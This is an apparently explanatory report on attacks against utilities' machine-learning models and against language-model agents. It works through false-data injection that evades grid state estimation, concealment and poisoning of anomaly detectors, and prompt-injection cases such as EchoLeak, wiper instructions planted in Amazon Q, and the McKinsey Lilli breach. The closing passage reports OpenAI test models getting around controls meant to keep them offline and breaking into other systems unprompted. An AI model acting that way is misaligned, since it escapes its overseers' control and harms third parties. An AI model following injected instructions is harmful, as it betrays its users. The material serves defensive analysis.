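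Load forecasting models predict how much electricity or water customers will use over the next hours or days, so the operator can schedule generators and pumps. Predictive maintenance models use vibration, temperature and similar data to estimate when a machine is likely to fail. Anomaly detectors learn the normal pattern of readings and raise an alarm when new readings deviate from it, whether because of a fault or an intruder.

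Most of these models advise people rather than control equipment, so their errors do harm through the decisions people make. A forecast that is too low can force the operator to buy expensive power at short notice, and a missed warning about a worn bearing can lead to the loss of a pump. *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems* (Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of power grid controllers, in which changes to the demand data too slight to notice by eye raised the controllers' costs by an average of 8,500 percent. Few attackers would gain from raising these costs, though a dishonest electricity trader might. An intruder has a clearer reason to attack an anomaly detector, because it may reveal the intrusion.

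All these models can depend on the same chain of equipment. Sensors send readings to programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which pass them to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. The SCADA system displays the readings in the control room, and a database called the historian stores them. Someone who can alter readings along this route can give both the models and the staff false data.

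### False readings that fit the grid

Grid operators have long checked meter readings against one another because meters fail. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed how an attacker can get false readings past this check. The attack targets state estimation, which calculates the condition of the whole grid from a limited number of imperfect meters. State estimation doesn't use machine learning, because engineers derive its model from the layout of the grid instead of training it on examples. But a learned anomaly detector also compares readings with a model's predictions, so an attacker can get past either one with false readings that fit those predictions.

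State estimation in its simplified form assumes that

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings and x is the list of unknown state variables, which in this version are voltage angles. A voltage angle measures how far the alternating voltage at one point lags behind the voltage at another. The matrix H describes how the angles determine the readings, and e is the list of meter errors.

In an invented example, a grid has one power station and two towns, A and B, with a line between each pair of these three places. The lags at A and B behind the station are x₁ and x₂, in units where a difference of one unit sends one megawatt (MW) along a line. The line from the station to A then carries x₁, the line from the station to B carries x₂, and the line from A to B carries x₂ − x₁. The rows of H are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1).

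Suppose the true flows are 50, 80 and 30 MW, but the meters read 51, 80 and 32. The control centre looks for the x̂ that fits these readings best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to more accurate meters. If all three are equally accurate, the formula gives x̂ = (50, 81), which predicts readings of 50, 81 and 31. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual and predicted readings. Here it is (1, −1, 1), which has length √3, or about 1.7. The control centre raises an alarm if the length exceeds a threshold τ, which it sets according to how many false alarms it can accept. This example uses τ = 4.

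An attacker now wants the control centre to believe that the line to B carries 30 MW less than it does. The table shows two ways to try.

| Readings | Station to A | Station to B | A to B | Length of residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 51 | 80 | 32 | 1.7 | No |
| One reading lowered by 30 | 51 | 50 | 32 | 19.1 | Yes |
| Two readings lowered by 30 | 51 | 50 | 2 | 1.7 | No |

Changing only the reading for the line to B causes an alarm because no possible pair of angles would produce those three flows. To avoid this, the attacker first chooses the error c that he wants in the estimate, here (0, −30). He then adds a = Hc to the readings, which works out as (0, −30, −30). The estimate moves from (50, 81) to (50, 51), but the residual stays exactly the same. The proof holds for a grid of any size:

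‖(z + a) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂ + (a − Hc)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖ ≤ τ

The check tests only whether the readings agree with one another, so these false readings pass because they describe a grid that could exist. If the line to B can safely carry 90 MW, an operator who sees 50 MW on it might send another 30 MW along it, raising the real flow from 80 MW to 110 MW.

The number of meters an attacker needs depends on how many spare readings the grid has. With m meters and n state variables, a false reading has to satisfy m − n independent conditions to leave the residual unchanged. An attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can therefore always find one that does. In the invented grid, any two of the three meters are enough. One of the larger standard test grids has 300 buses (the junctions where lines meet) and 1,122 meters, so an attacker with a random set of meters would need more than 800 to be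 sure of succeeding. When Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who could choose which of this grid's meters to control, he usually needed only 10 to put a specific error into one state variable.

### What the attacker must know and reach

In a journal version with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) are more open about how hard this would be. The attacker must know H, which changes whenever maintenance or a fault takes a line out of service, and normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker must also tamper with meters in protected substations or alter their readings on the way to the control centre. Even then, experienced staff may notice something wrong. The linear equation is an approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids, so false readings based on it may have a limited effect there.

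The journal version also shows how an attacker can use the small errors that the check tolerates. In the invented grid, an attacker who controls only the meter on the line to B could raise its reading by up to 9.9 MW or lower it by up to 3.9 MW without triggering an alarm.

The 2009 paper suggests that an attacker could get H by breaking into the control centre. But an intruder who gets that far may have simpler ways to cause a blackout. In December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened the circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers without needing to deceive a state estimator. False readings would be more useful to someone who wants the operators to cause the damage themselves, or who wants a blackout to look like an accident.

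### Hiding an attack from a learned detector

Engineers can build a learned detector without writing out the equations of the plant. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), Erba, Taormina and colleagues attacked one that uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Training on normal readings teaches the network to rebuild them well. When somebody interferes with the plant, the rebuilt values differ from the actual readings, and the detector raises an alarm if the error stays high for long enough.

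In these tests, the attacker has already disturbed the plant and wants to hide it. He looks for changes δ that minimise

(1/n) Σ [x̂ᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ)]²

where xᵢ is now the true reading of sensor i, n is the number of sensors and x̂ᵢ is what the network rebuilds from the altered readings. For every sensor he can't reach, δᵢ is zero.

Erba and colleagues compared three ways to evade an anomaly detector. A replay attack sends old readings from a normal day and requires no knowledge of the detector. A white-box attacker knows the detector and its thresholds, and changes readings one at a time until the detector would no longer raise an alarm. A black-box attacker can't see or query the detector, but eavesdrops on normal operation and uses those readings to train an autoencoder that turns suspicious readings into normal-looking ones.

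The researchers used a simulated water network with 43 sensors and data from 82 sensors at WADI, a small, real water distribution plant that a Singapore university built for research. The table shows recall, the share of time under attack that the detector recognised as an attack. Lower recall is better for the attacker.

| Method | Simulated network, all sensors | WADI, all sensors | Simulated network, one PLC's sensors | WADI, one PLC's sensors |
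|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| White-box | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Replay worked best for an attacker who controlled every sensor. With only some of them, replay could make the attack easier to detect, because old readings from one part of the plant conflicted with current readings from another. In one series of tests on the simulated network, replaying fewer than about 95 percent of the readings set off more alarms than no concealment. Lowering one reading in the three-line grid has the same problem. The white-box attacker avoided this conflict and needed only 4 of WADI's 82 sensors to cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12.

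The black-box attacker, who has no access to the detector, is a more realistic threat. With sixteen hours of eavesdropped data, this attacker could reduce the detector's recall at WADI to 0.24, and computing each set of false readings took about five milliseconds. Black-box changes also worked against two other kinds of neural network. Erba and colleagues ran the detector live at WADI and interfered with the plant five times, for between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five without concealment, and none when either the white-box or the black-box method was used. They simulated the attacker's changes to the readings, so the test shows that the computation is fast enough but not how an intruder would gain the access needed to make those changes.

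Even before anyone attacked the detector itself, it also missed 32 to 40 percent of the time that the system it monitored was under attack, so a utility that relied on it alone would already have been exposed.

Detectors trained on labelled examples of both attacks and harmless events held up better. In *Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers this way on data from a scaled-down power system with two generators and four breakers. They then used a standard method to find and alter the input features that matter most to a model. The performance of the two best classifiers fell by 6 and 11 percentage points, and training on altered examples recovered some of the loss. Moradpoor and colleagues ran a similar study on a virtual chlorination plant, with a detector that monitors how much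 power the pumps draw. Accuracy fell there too, by amounts that varied with the algorithm and the attack. The studies differ in their data, attacks and measures, so these results don't show that labelled training is safer in general.

Attackers have faked sensor readings outside the laboratory. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, fed false readings to the monitoring system while it changed the centrifuges' speed. There was no known machine learning model to fool, but the attackers had the access, patience and knowledge of the process that Erba and colleagues assume an attacker has.

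### Poisoned records of normal operation

An attacker could also corrupt the data a detector uses to learn what is normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, using 11 detectors and data from SWaT, a research plant for water treatment. They added readings taken during attacks to the training data, in amounts equal to 1 to 10 percent of the clean data, so that the detectors would treat them as normal. They then tested each detector on untampered data.

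The table covers seven of the detectors. The F1 score combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the largest drop across all the poisoning tests.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean training | Attacks missed, clean training | Largest drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Rebuilds a sequence of readings | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
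| Local outlier factor | Compares how crowded its surroundings are | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Autoencoder | Rebuilds a single set of readings | 0.87 | 20% | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbours | Measures the distance to similar past readings | 0.85 | 23% | 0.65 |
| One-class SVM | Draws a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 29% | 0.07 |
| PCA | Keeps only the main patterns in the data | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
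| Isolation forest | Counts how easily it can separate a reading from the rest | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |

With 1 percent bad records, the score of the LSTM autoencoder, the best detector on clean data, fell from 0.88 to 0.44. Scores fell even more for nearest neighbours and local outlier factor because they compare each new reading with individual old ones. If an attack is among the old readings, the next similar attack looks normal. PCA and isolation forest summarise the data as a whole, so a few bad records change little.

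A utility therefore has to choose between a detector that misses fewer attacks and one that still works after someone tampers with its records. PCA looks like a reasonable compromise, and it trained in 1.5 seconds versus 140 for the LSTM autoencoder. But Ozbek and colleagues used data from one plant and didn't tune every detector equally. They also took the poisoned records from the same collection of attacks as the test, which few real attackers could match so closely.

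Adding random noise to some normal records did almost no harm, though only one strength of noise was tested. Attack records can also get into training data by accident, for example when an engineer exports a month of history and forgets that it includes an intrusion. The defence in both cases is to control who can change the historian and to check what goes into the training set.

### Attackers who have reached utilities

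The recorded attacks on utilities all began with networks, passwords or exposed equipment, and none seems to have targeted a machine learning model.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has linked about 75 percent of more than 200 incidents affecting infrastructure to states. The mix of attackers is very different for hospitals and email users. The NCSC's figure probably depends in part on who is counting, since an intelligence agency is well placed to recognise a foreign intelligence service and may never hear about a small extortion case. The incidents can also include spying and pre-positioning, not only attempts to cut off power or water.

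Volt Typhoon is the clearest example of pre-positioning. In February 2024, US agencies and their partners in four other countries attributed the group to the Chinese state, which denies involvement. The US agencies had high confidence that the group was entering office networks so that it could move on to OT and disrupt services in a crisis. Its victims included energy and water companies, and it had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The intruders exploited flaws in internet-facing equipment, then used stolen accounts and the administration tools already on the victims' computers, so that their activity looked like ordinary maintenance. No resulting interruption of service is publicly known.

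Volt Typhoon was in the network of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days. According to the security company Dragos, the intruders took data on how the utility ran its operational technology and on the layout of its grid. A false-data attack would require this kind of information, but someone planning to open breakers by hand would want it too.

On 7 April 2025, somebody opened a valve at a dam by Lake Risevatnet in western Norway and left it open for about four hours. The extra flow, nearly 500 litres a second, was well within the riverbed's capacity, and nobody was hurt. The dam mainly served a fish farm. The owner suspected that the attackers got in through a weak password on a control panel that anyone could reach over the internet. In August 2025, the head of Norway's security police publicly blamed pro-Russian hackers, and a video of the control panel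 had circulated on Telegram. Russia's embassy rejected the accusation. The attackers mainly gained attention, which is consistent with hacktivists or a state posing as them.

The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 was more serious. Intruders hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, found that the intruders entered the wind and solar sites through firewall devices that didn't require a second proof of identity. They then damaged the controllers' built-in software and deleted files. The sites lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software stopped the intruders' file-destroying program.

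Investigators agree that Russia was responsible but disagree about which part of the Russian state was involved. CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group that Western governments tie to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security company ESET instead attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence.

In Minnesota, utilities reported at least 30 water-related incidents on 26 and 27 July 2026. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that, while the United States was at war with Iran, intruders attacked the operational technology (OT) of 30 community water systems, and that there were signs of Iranian involvement. Attribution remains uncertain. Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026) reports that outside experts suspected Iran but federal officials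 did not formally accuse it. President Trump said he did not believe Iran was responsible and blamed Minnesota.

In the broader wave of attacks on water systems, hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution, according to *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). Sabin also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers had forced a British power plant to shut down for four days at about the same time, without affecting the wider electricity supply. An expert at the security company Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. The type of plant and the equipment involved are not public.

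Insiders have also attacked utilities. In March 2019, a former employee of a rural water district in Kansas logged in with an account the district had never closed and switched off the process that disinfects the water.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of a campaign in which attackers use AI but do not target a model. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), concerns a widely used family of controllers, some of which run safety systems. It does not name the attackers.

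The attackers first use commercial internet-scanning services to find PLCs with old software, default passwords or no passwords. An AI system helps them write Python programs with snap7, a free software library that uses the PLCs' own communication protocol. These programs look like ordinary monitoring tools, but they can read and change a PLC's memory, including the logic that controls when it starts a pump. They have read from and written to controllers, and the agencies think the attackers are probably testing their tools and studying targets to disrupt later.

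The agencies write that AI assistance is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools. They don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts or how much time it saved. Independent experts gave Sabin a similar but more modest account. Hackers once had to buy a controller or study its manuals before they could attack it. AI shortens that preparation, but hackers still exploit the same weaknesses.

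The attackers' disguise may also help them evade anomaly detectors. A program that behaves like a monitoring tool, or an intruder who uses the administrator's own software, may look normal to a learned detector even if the attackers didn't set out to fool one. The agencies recommend looking for signs that don't depend on a program's appearance, such as connections from computers that engineers don't use or PLC changes without a matching work order.

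### Does AI help weak attackers?

*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (2020), a policy brief from Georgetown University's CSET, predicted that machine learning would help skilled attackers of industrial systems but not less skilled ones. The August 2026 warning seems to contradict this, since a tool that reduces the need for expertise should help beginners most.

However, the two claims concern different parts of an attack. CSET meant machine learning that models the industrial process. An attacker would train a model on a plant's data and use it to predict, for instance, what happens to the pressure in a pipe if two valves close at once. The attacker could then rehearse attacks, so fewer would fail. But stealing the data first would require a long stay inside the network, so only an advanced attacker could benefit. The US agencies describe AI that writes code, based on public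 information, for getting into a PLC and changing its memory.

If a pumping station's controller is open to the internet, a beginner with an AI-written script might manage to change a number in its memory without knowing whether that number sets the pressure, the time on a display or nothing. Changing numbers at random and hoping for a visible effect may be enough for a hacktivist, but bursting a particular main at a chosen moment requires knowledge of the process. The agencies' evidence therefore doesn't refute what CSET predicted about process models, and nobody seems to have reported an attack that used one.

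It does count against a broader reading of the prediction, that AI in general would not make weak attackers of industrial systems more capable. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the agencies haven't said who the attackers are. If they work for a state, the campaign shows that AI saves time for people who could have carried out the attacks without it. Sabin's sources talk mainly about state-backed hackers, and suspected Iranian groups had studied American PLCs for years. A better test would be whether people with no record of industrial attacks, at OC1 or OC2 on RAND's scale, disrupted a plant with AI-written tools. Researchers have begun to test what AI agents can do on simulated utilities.

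Cheaper preparation can also change which utilities are worth attacking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group finds 200 exposed controllers, that 1 in 50 would give it a disruption worth $10,000 in publicity, and that it can't tell in advance which ones. If preparing for each controller takes $500 of a specialist's time, the group would spend $100,000 to gain $40,000, so it doesn't attack. If AI cuts the cost to $50 per controller, the group would spend $10,000 for the same gain. Small water systems have been partly protected by the effort needed to learn their equipment, and they lose some of that protection when AI reduces the effort, even if no attacker becomes more skilled.

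CSET's two other predictions are closer to the laboratory work. It expected attackers to use models to generate fake sensor readings, either to make a plant damage itself or to hide an attack from a learned detector. It also thought they might cause so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention. Moradpoor and colleagues cite an experiment at SWaT that increased false alarms by up to 80 percent. There are no known cases of any of this at a working utility. CSET's first recommendation was to protect the historian, because an attacker could train models on its contents. The poisoning results add a second reason, since the utility may train its own models on the same data.

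### What US electricity and water operators must do

US electricity companies have detailed and mandatory security rules, while most water systems have very few. The table compares the main federal requirements.

| | Electricity | Drinking water |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards | Section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act, as amended in 2018 |
| Who sets and enforces them | The industry's reliability body, NERC, writes them; the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them; both can enforce them | Congress wrote them; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces them |
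| Who must comply | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid, generally 100 kilovolts and above | Community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people |
| What they must do | Control access, review security patches, record changes to important systems, train staff, manage suppliers and report incidents | Assess their risks, including those to computer systems, prepare an emergency plan, and review both every five years |

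An electricity company that violates a CIP standard can be fined more than $1 million a day. Section 1433 requires water systems to assess the risks to their computers, but it doesn't require them to change default passwords or take PLCs off the internet. Roughly four in five of the country's about 50,000 community water systems are too small for section 1433 to apply. In May 2024, the EPA reported that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September did not fully comply with the section.

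In March 2023, the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry groups challenged this in court, arguing among other things that the agency had exceeded its powers and imposed costs that small systems couldn't afford. The court suspended the policy, and the EPA withdrew it that October. Some states have their own rules.

The electricity rules have gaps too. They mostly leave out the local networks that bring power to homes, which the states oversee, and they set weaker requirements for sites whose loss would have little effect on the wider grid. An attack like the one on Poland could exploit those weaker requirements by hitting dozens of small wind and solar farms at once.

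Neither set of rules deals specifically with attacks on models. The CIP standards apply to equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A state estimator in a control room would normally meet this test, but a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand might not. Operators must track software changes on systems that qualify, but they could do so without noticing that someone had altered a detector's training data. A newer standard, which regulators approved in 2025 and will take effect in stages from 2028, will require many operators to watch for unusual activity inside their protected networks. More operators may then buy detectors that use machine learning, which would give intruders more reason to study how to evade or poison them.

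Small water systems lack staff as well as rules. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, head of the security company iCounter, said that a Midwestern water utility may have one IT person looking after everything from email to the PLCs. He called for direct funding, regional coordination and detection tools that utilities share. His company sells security, but the August 2026 advice supports his point about workload, because following it means listing every Siemens controller, testing and installing updates, separating networks and monitoring traffic. Shared detection would save each town from building its own detector. It would also make the detector a better target, as with a spam filter that guards millions of mailboxes, because an attacker who learned to get past it in one town could do the same in all the others.

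## Language-model agents as targets and as attackers

A water utility with only one IT employee has good reason to give some of that person's work to an AI agent, which could read incoming mail, search maintenance records and draft replies. Much of what the agent read would come from strangers, so an attacker could try to control it by writing to the utility. People have also used agents to break into networks, and in the summer of 2026 agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into other organisations' systems without anyone telling them to.

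### Why a language model can't keep instructions and data apart

A language model works on one list of tokens. When an agent summarises a letter, the software around the model joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the letter into a single list, t₁ to tₙ. The model then computes

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

which is the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the list and repeats the calculation. Every token in the list can affect the result, whoever wrote it. If the letter contains the words "forward last month's invoices to this address", they can make the model more likely to forward the invoices, much as the same words from the user would.

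Developers can mark text that comes from outside and train the model to prioritize the developers' instructions. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the outside text, but it doesn't rule it out.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack in which somebody types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, as David C, a technical director at the UK's NCSC, explained in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection in the same way. Google similarly describes prompt injection in its own office software as a problem that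 a company has to keep working on.

Partial defences are weak against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of malicious emails, and an attacker sends 300 different ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Most people would be satisfied with a spam filter that missed one advert in 100, but an attacker who wants a hospital's files may need only one success. But repeated attempts leave traces. David C recommends watching for failed actions by the agent, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack before it works.

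David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that has more authority than the person making a request and can be tricked into using it for them. The designer should therefore limit what the model can do. One simple rule is that a model reading an outsider's text keeps only the privileges the designer would give that outsider. A hospital agent that summarises letters from other clinics could write its summaries, but it couldn't open other patients' records or send email. Ordinary software would have to enforce this limit, since the model can't do so reliably. The limit would make the agent less useful and still leave some risk. David C writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

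### An email, a software update and an old database flaw

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search the email and files its user can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. In the paper's threat model, the attacker wants an organisation's confidential information but has no account there, can't query Copilot, and can only send an employee an email or a document.

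The email was worded like a normal business request to a person, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with other material. Instructions hidden in the email made Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. The email also included an instruction not to mention it as a source. Two other safeguards should have removed the link and blocked the image, but they failed because of ordinary gaps in their rules.

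Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Aim Security published the details on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first real-world exploit of its kind, but Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. The researchers demonstrated that one email could have been enough to exploit a product already on sale.

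In July 2025, an intruder added text to the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, a programming assistant that can run commands on a developer's computer. The text instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access credential with overly broad permissions let the intruder change the extension's public code, and Amazon's release process automatically included the change in version 1.84.0. Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, reports that the intruder planted the text on 13 July, that Amazon released it on 17 July, and that one million developers use the assistant. A syntax error stopped the added code from running, and AWS reported no harm to customers.

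404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the intruder claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater" and to have had enough access to do far more damage. If that is true, the attacker was closer to a hacktivist than to a criminal. The case combines the two kinds of attack, because the intruder broke into Amazon's development process to give the model instructions.

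On 28 February 2026 the security startup CodeWall directed its AI agent at Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. The agent had no password or inside knowledge, but it found parts of the system that didn't require a login. One of them was open to SQL injection, an older kind of weakness. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* claims that within two hours the agent could read and change the whole database, including 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files.

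The database also held Lilli's system prompts, the instructions that control how the assistant behaves. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the agent could have rewritten 95 of them. A malicious intruder could have made Lilli give slightly wrong financial advice to thousands of consultants without changing the model or its training data. CodeWall writes that such a change would leave no trace in the logs. The security analyst Edward Kiledjian considers this claim too absolute, because whether a change leaves a trace depends on what the operator records.

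Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, finds the flaw credible but the claimed scale unproven. He objects that CodeWall doesn't separate the data its agent could have reached from the data it opened or copied. McKinsey said an outside investigation had found no evidence that anyone unauthorised had accessed client data, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that McKinsey fixed the flaws within a day of CodeWall's notice. CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts could both be true. CodeWall sells automated attack testing, so the story advertised its product.

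D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, classes the case as an ordinary software failure that happened to reach an AI system. That seems right about how the intruder got in. The possible consequences are newer, because an intruder who can edit a paragraph of the assistant's instructions can change what it tells staff across the whole organisation. A hospital that keeps its assistant's instructions in the same database as its everyday records would have the same problem.

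### Tools for sale and known victims

In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported that criminals were selling prompt-injection tools on closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes four products that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. One sample, a harmless-looking confidentiality agreement, contained a command to send all spreadsheet files to an email address. Calendar invitations can be especially convenient for attackers because some programs add them to the recipient's calendar before anyone accepts them, and an agent may then read them when summarising the day.

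These adverts are evidence that sellers expect to find buyers, but not that the tools work or that anybody has lost data to them. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that an agent would process the command in the PDF as intended, given where the text sits in the file. As late as November 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) noted that Proofpoint had not established widespread exploitation, and it named no victims.

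Proofpoint mentions one case outside the laboratory. Earlier in 2026, the research group Unit 42 found a scam web page with hidden text meant to get an AI system that reviews adverts to approve the page. Spammers have long tried to get adverts past filters by adding words typical of legitimate email, and this page used written instructions for the same purpose.

Google looked for similar attempts across the public web and published the results in April 2026. It searched for common phrases such as "if you are an AI" in an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, used a model to sort the matches, and had people check the result. Most matches were articles about prompt injection. Many of the rest were pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, or attempts to make assistants recommend a business. Google found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly crude ones that looked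 like experiments. Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the increase may have started from a very small number. The search also missed most social media, private email and any wording Google didn't look for.

Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little incentive to change their methods while tricking people still works so well, which fits the earlier comparison of two insurance frauds. But at $150 a month, even the amateurs at RAND's lowest level could afford to try the attack, and it becomes more attractive as more agents gain access to something valuable.

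### One assistant in many organisations

Hospitals and utilities tend to buy the same few assistants. An attacker who learns to get past one assistant's safeguards can reuse the method on every customer. Suppose this takes a fixed amount F of research, that each further attempt costs c, and that an attempt succeeds with probability p and then earns B. The number of organisations N that the attacker has to target to break even is

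N = F / (p × B − c)

If F is $60,000, p is 0.1, B is $5,000 and c is $20 (invented numbers), the attacker breaks even at 125 organisations. If each hospital had its own assistant with its own safeguards, he would have to spend $60,000 to gain an average of $500, and he wouldn't bother. A large email provider's spam filter is worth attacking because the same attack can be reused against many users.

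A shared assistant can also be easier to repair. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for every customer at once, with no action needed from them. AWS removed the altered version of Amazon Q from distribution but had to ask customers to delete the copies they had already installed. Central control also makes customers depend on the supplier. The hospitals that used Copilot between January and May 2025 couldn't have repaired the flaw themselves, and presumably didn't know about it.

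Many organisations at risk already use agents. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, in which 28 percent said their organisations regularly used agents and 72 percent said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. The security company Imprivata, which commissioned the survey, has an interest in the problem. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* reports that, among 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, 82 percent said staff used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53 percent a year earlier.

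In 2024, a note-taking agent joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through an old recurring invitation, transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom had left the hospital. No attacker was involved, but one who could insert instructions into such an agent would have had the same access to the discussion and the recipients.

The harm depends on which systems the operator has connected to the agent. An office assistant at a utility usually can't open a valve, but it may be able to find network drawings, controller manuals and passwords that employees have emailed to each other. Volt Typhoon's intruders collected similar information after breaking into the utility in Littleton. In a hospital, an agent with access to records and orders could also change them. As with the instructions hidden in cancer scans, the attacker may only need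 to control one file that the hospital receives.

An attack might also spread from one organisation to the next. Help Net Security describes a demonstration called Morris II, in which an email containing malicious instructions entered the database of an AI email assistant, and the assistant then wrote emails containing the same instructions and some confidential information. No such outbreak is publicly known.

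Attackers can also hijack an agent without prompt injection. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's email and documents, because the agent's software didn't check whether clicks came from a person. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), the flaw was most serious when the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. As with Lilli, the mistake was ordinary but mattered because of the agent's privileges.

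### Agents that people direct

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the agent had done 80 to 90 percent of the work.

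People still chose the campaign's targets, checked the results and made the key decisions, as Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, points out in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. They had to check the results because the model sometimes reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist or misdescribed a target's data. Irregular concludes that the system made a skilled team faster. The AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers may likewise have helped people who were already capable.

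An ordinary threat model covers this kind of attacker with little change. The state still has its usual goals and fear of exposure, and the agent reduces the effort each attempt takes. The agent also gives defenders a new opportunity, because Anthropic could see the activity on its own service and ban the accounts. It couldn't have done so if the group had run an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on the group's own computers.

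In its test on Lilli, CodeWall gave the agent slightly more freedom. The agent suggested McKinsey as a target, citing the firm's policy of accepting reports from security researchers, and people at CodeWall decided to go ahead. Kiledjian questions whether that policy allowed anyone to explore a working database. If it didn't, the agent's suggestion would hardly excuse CodeWall for acting on it.

### Agents that attacked without being told to

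In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

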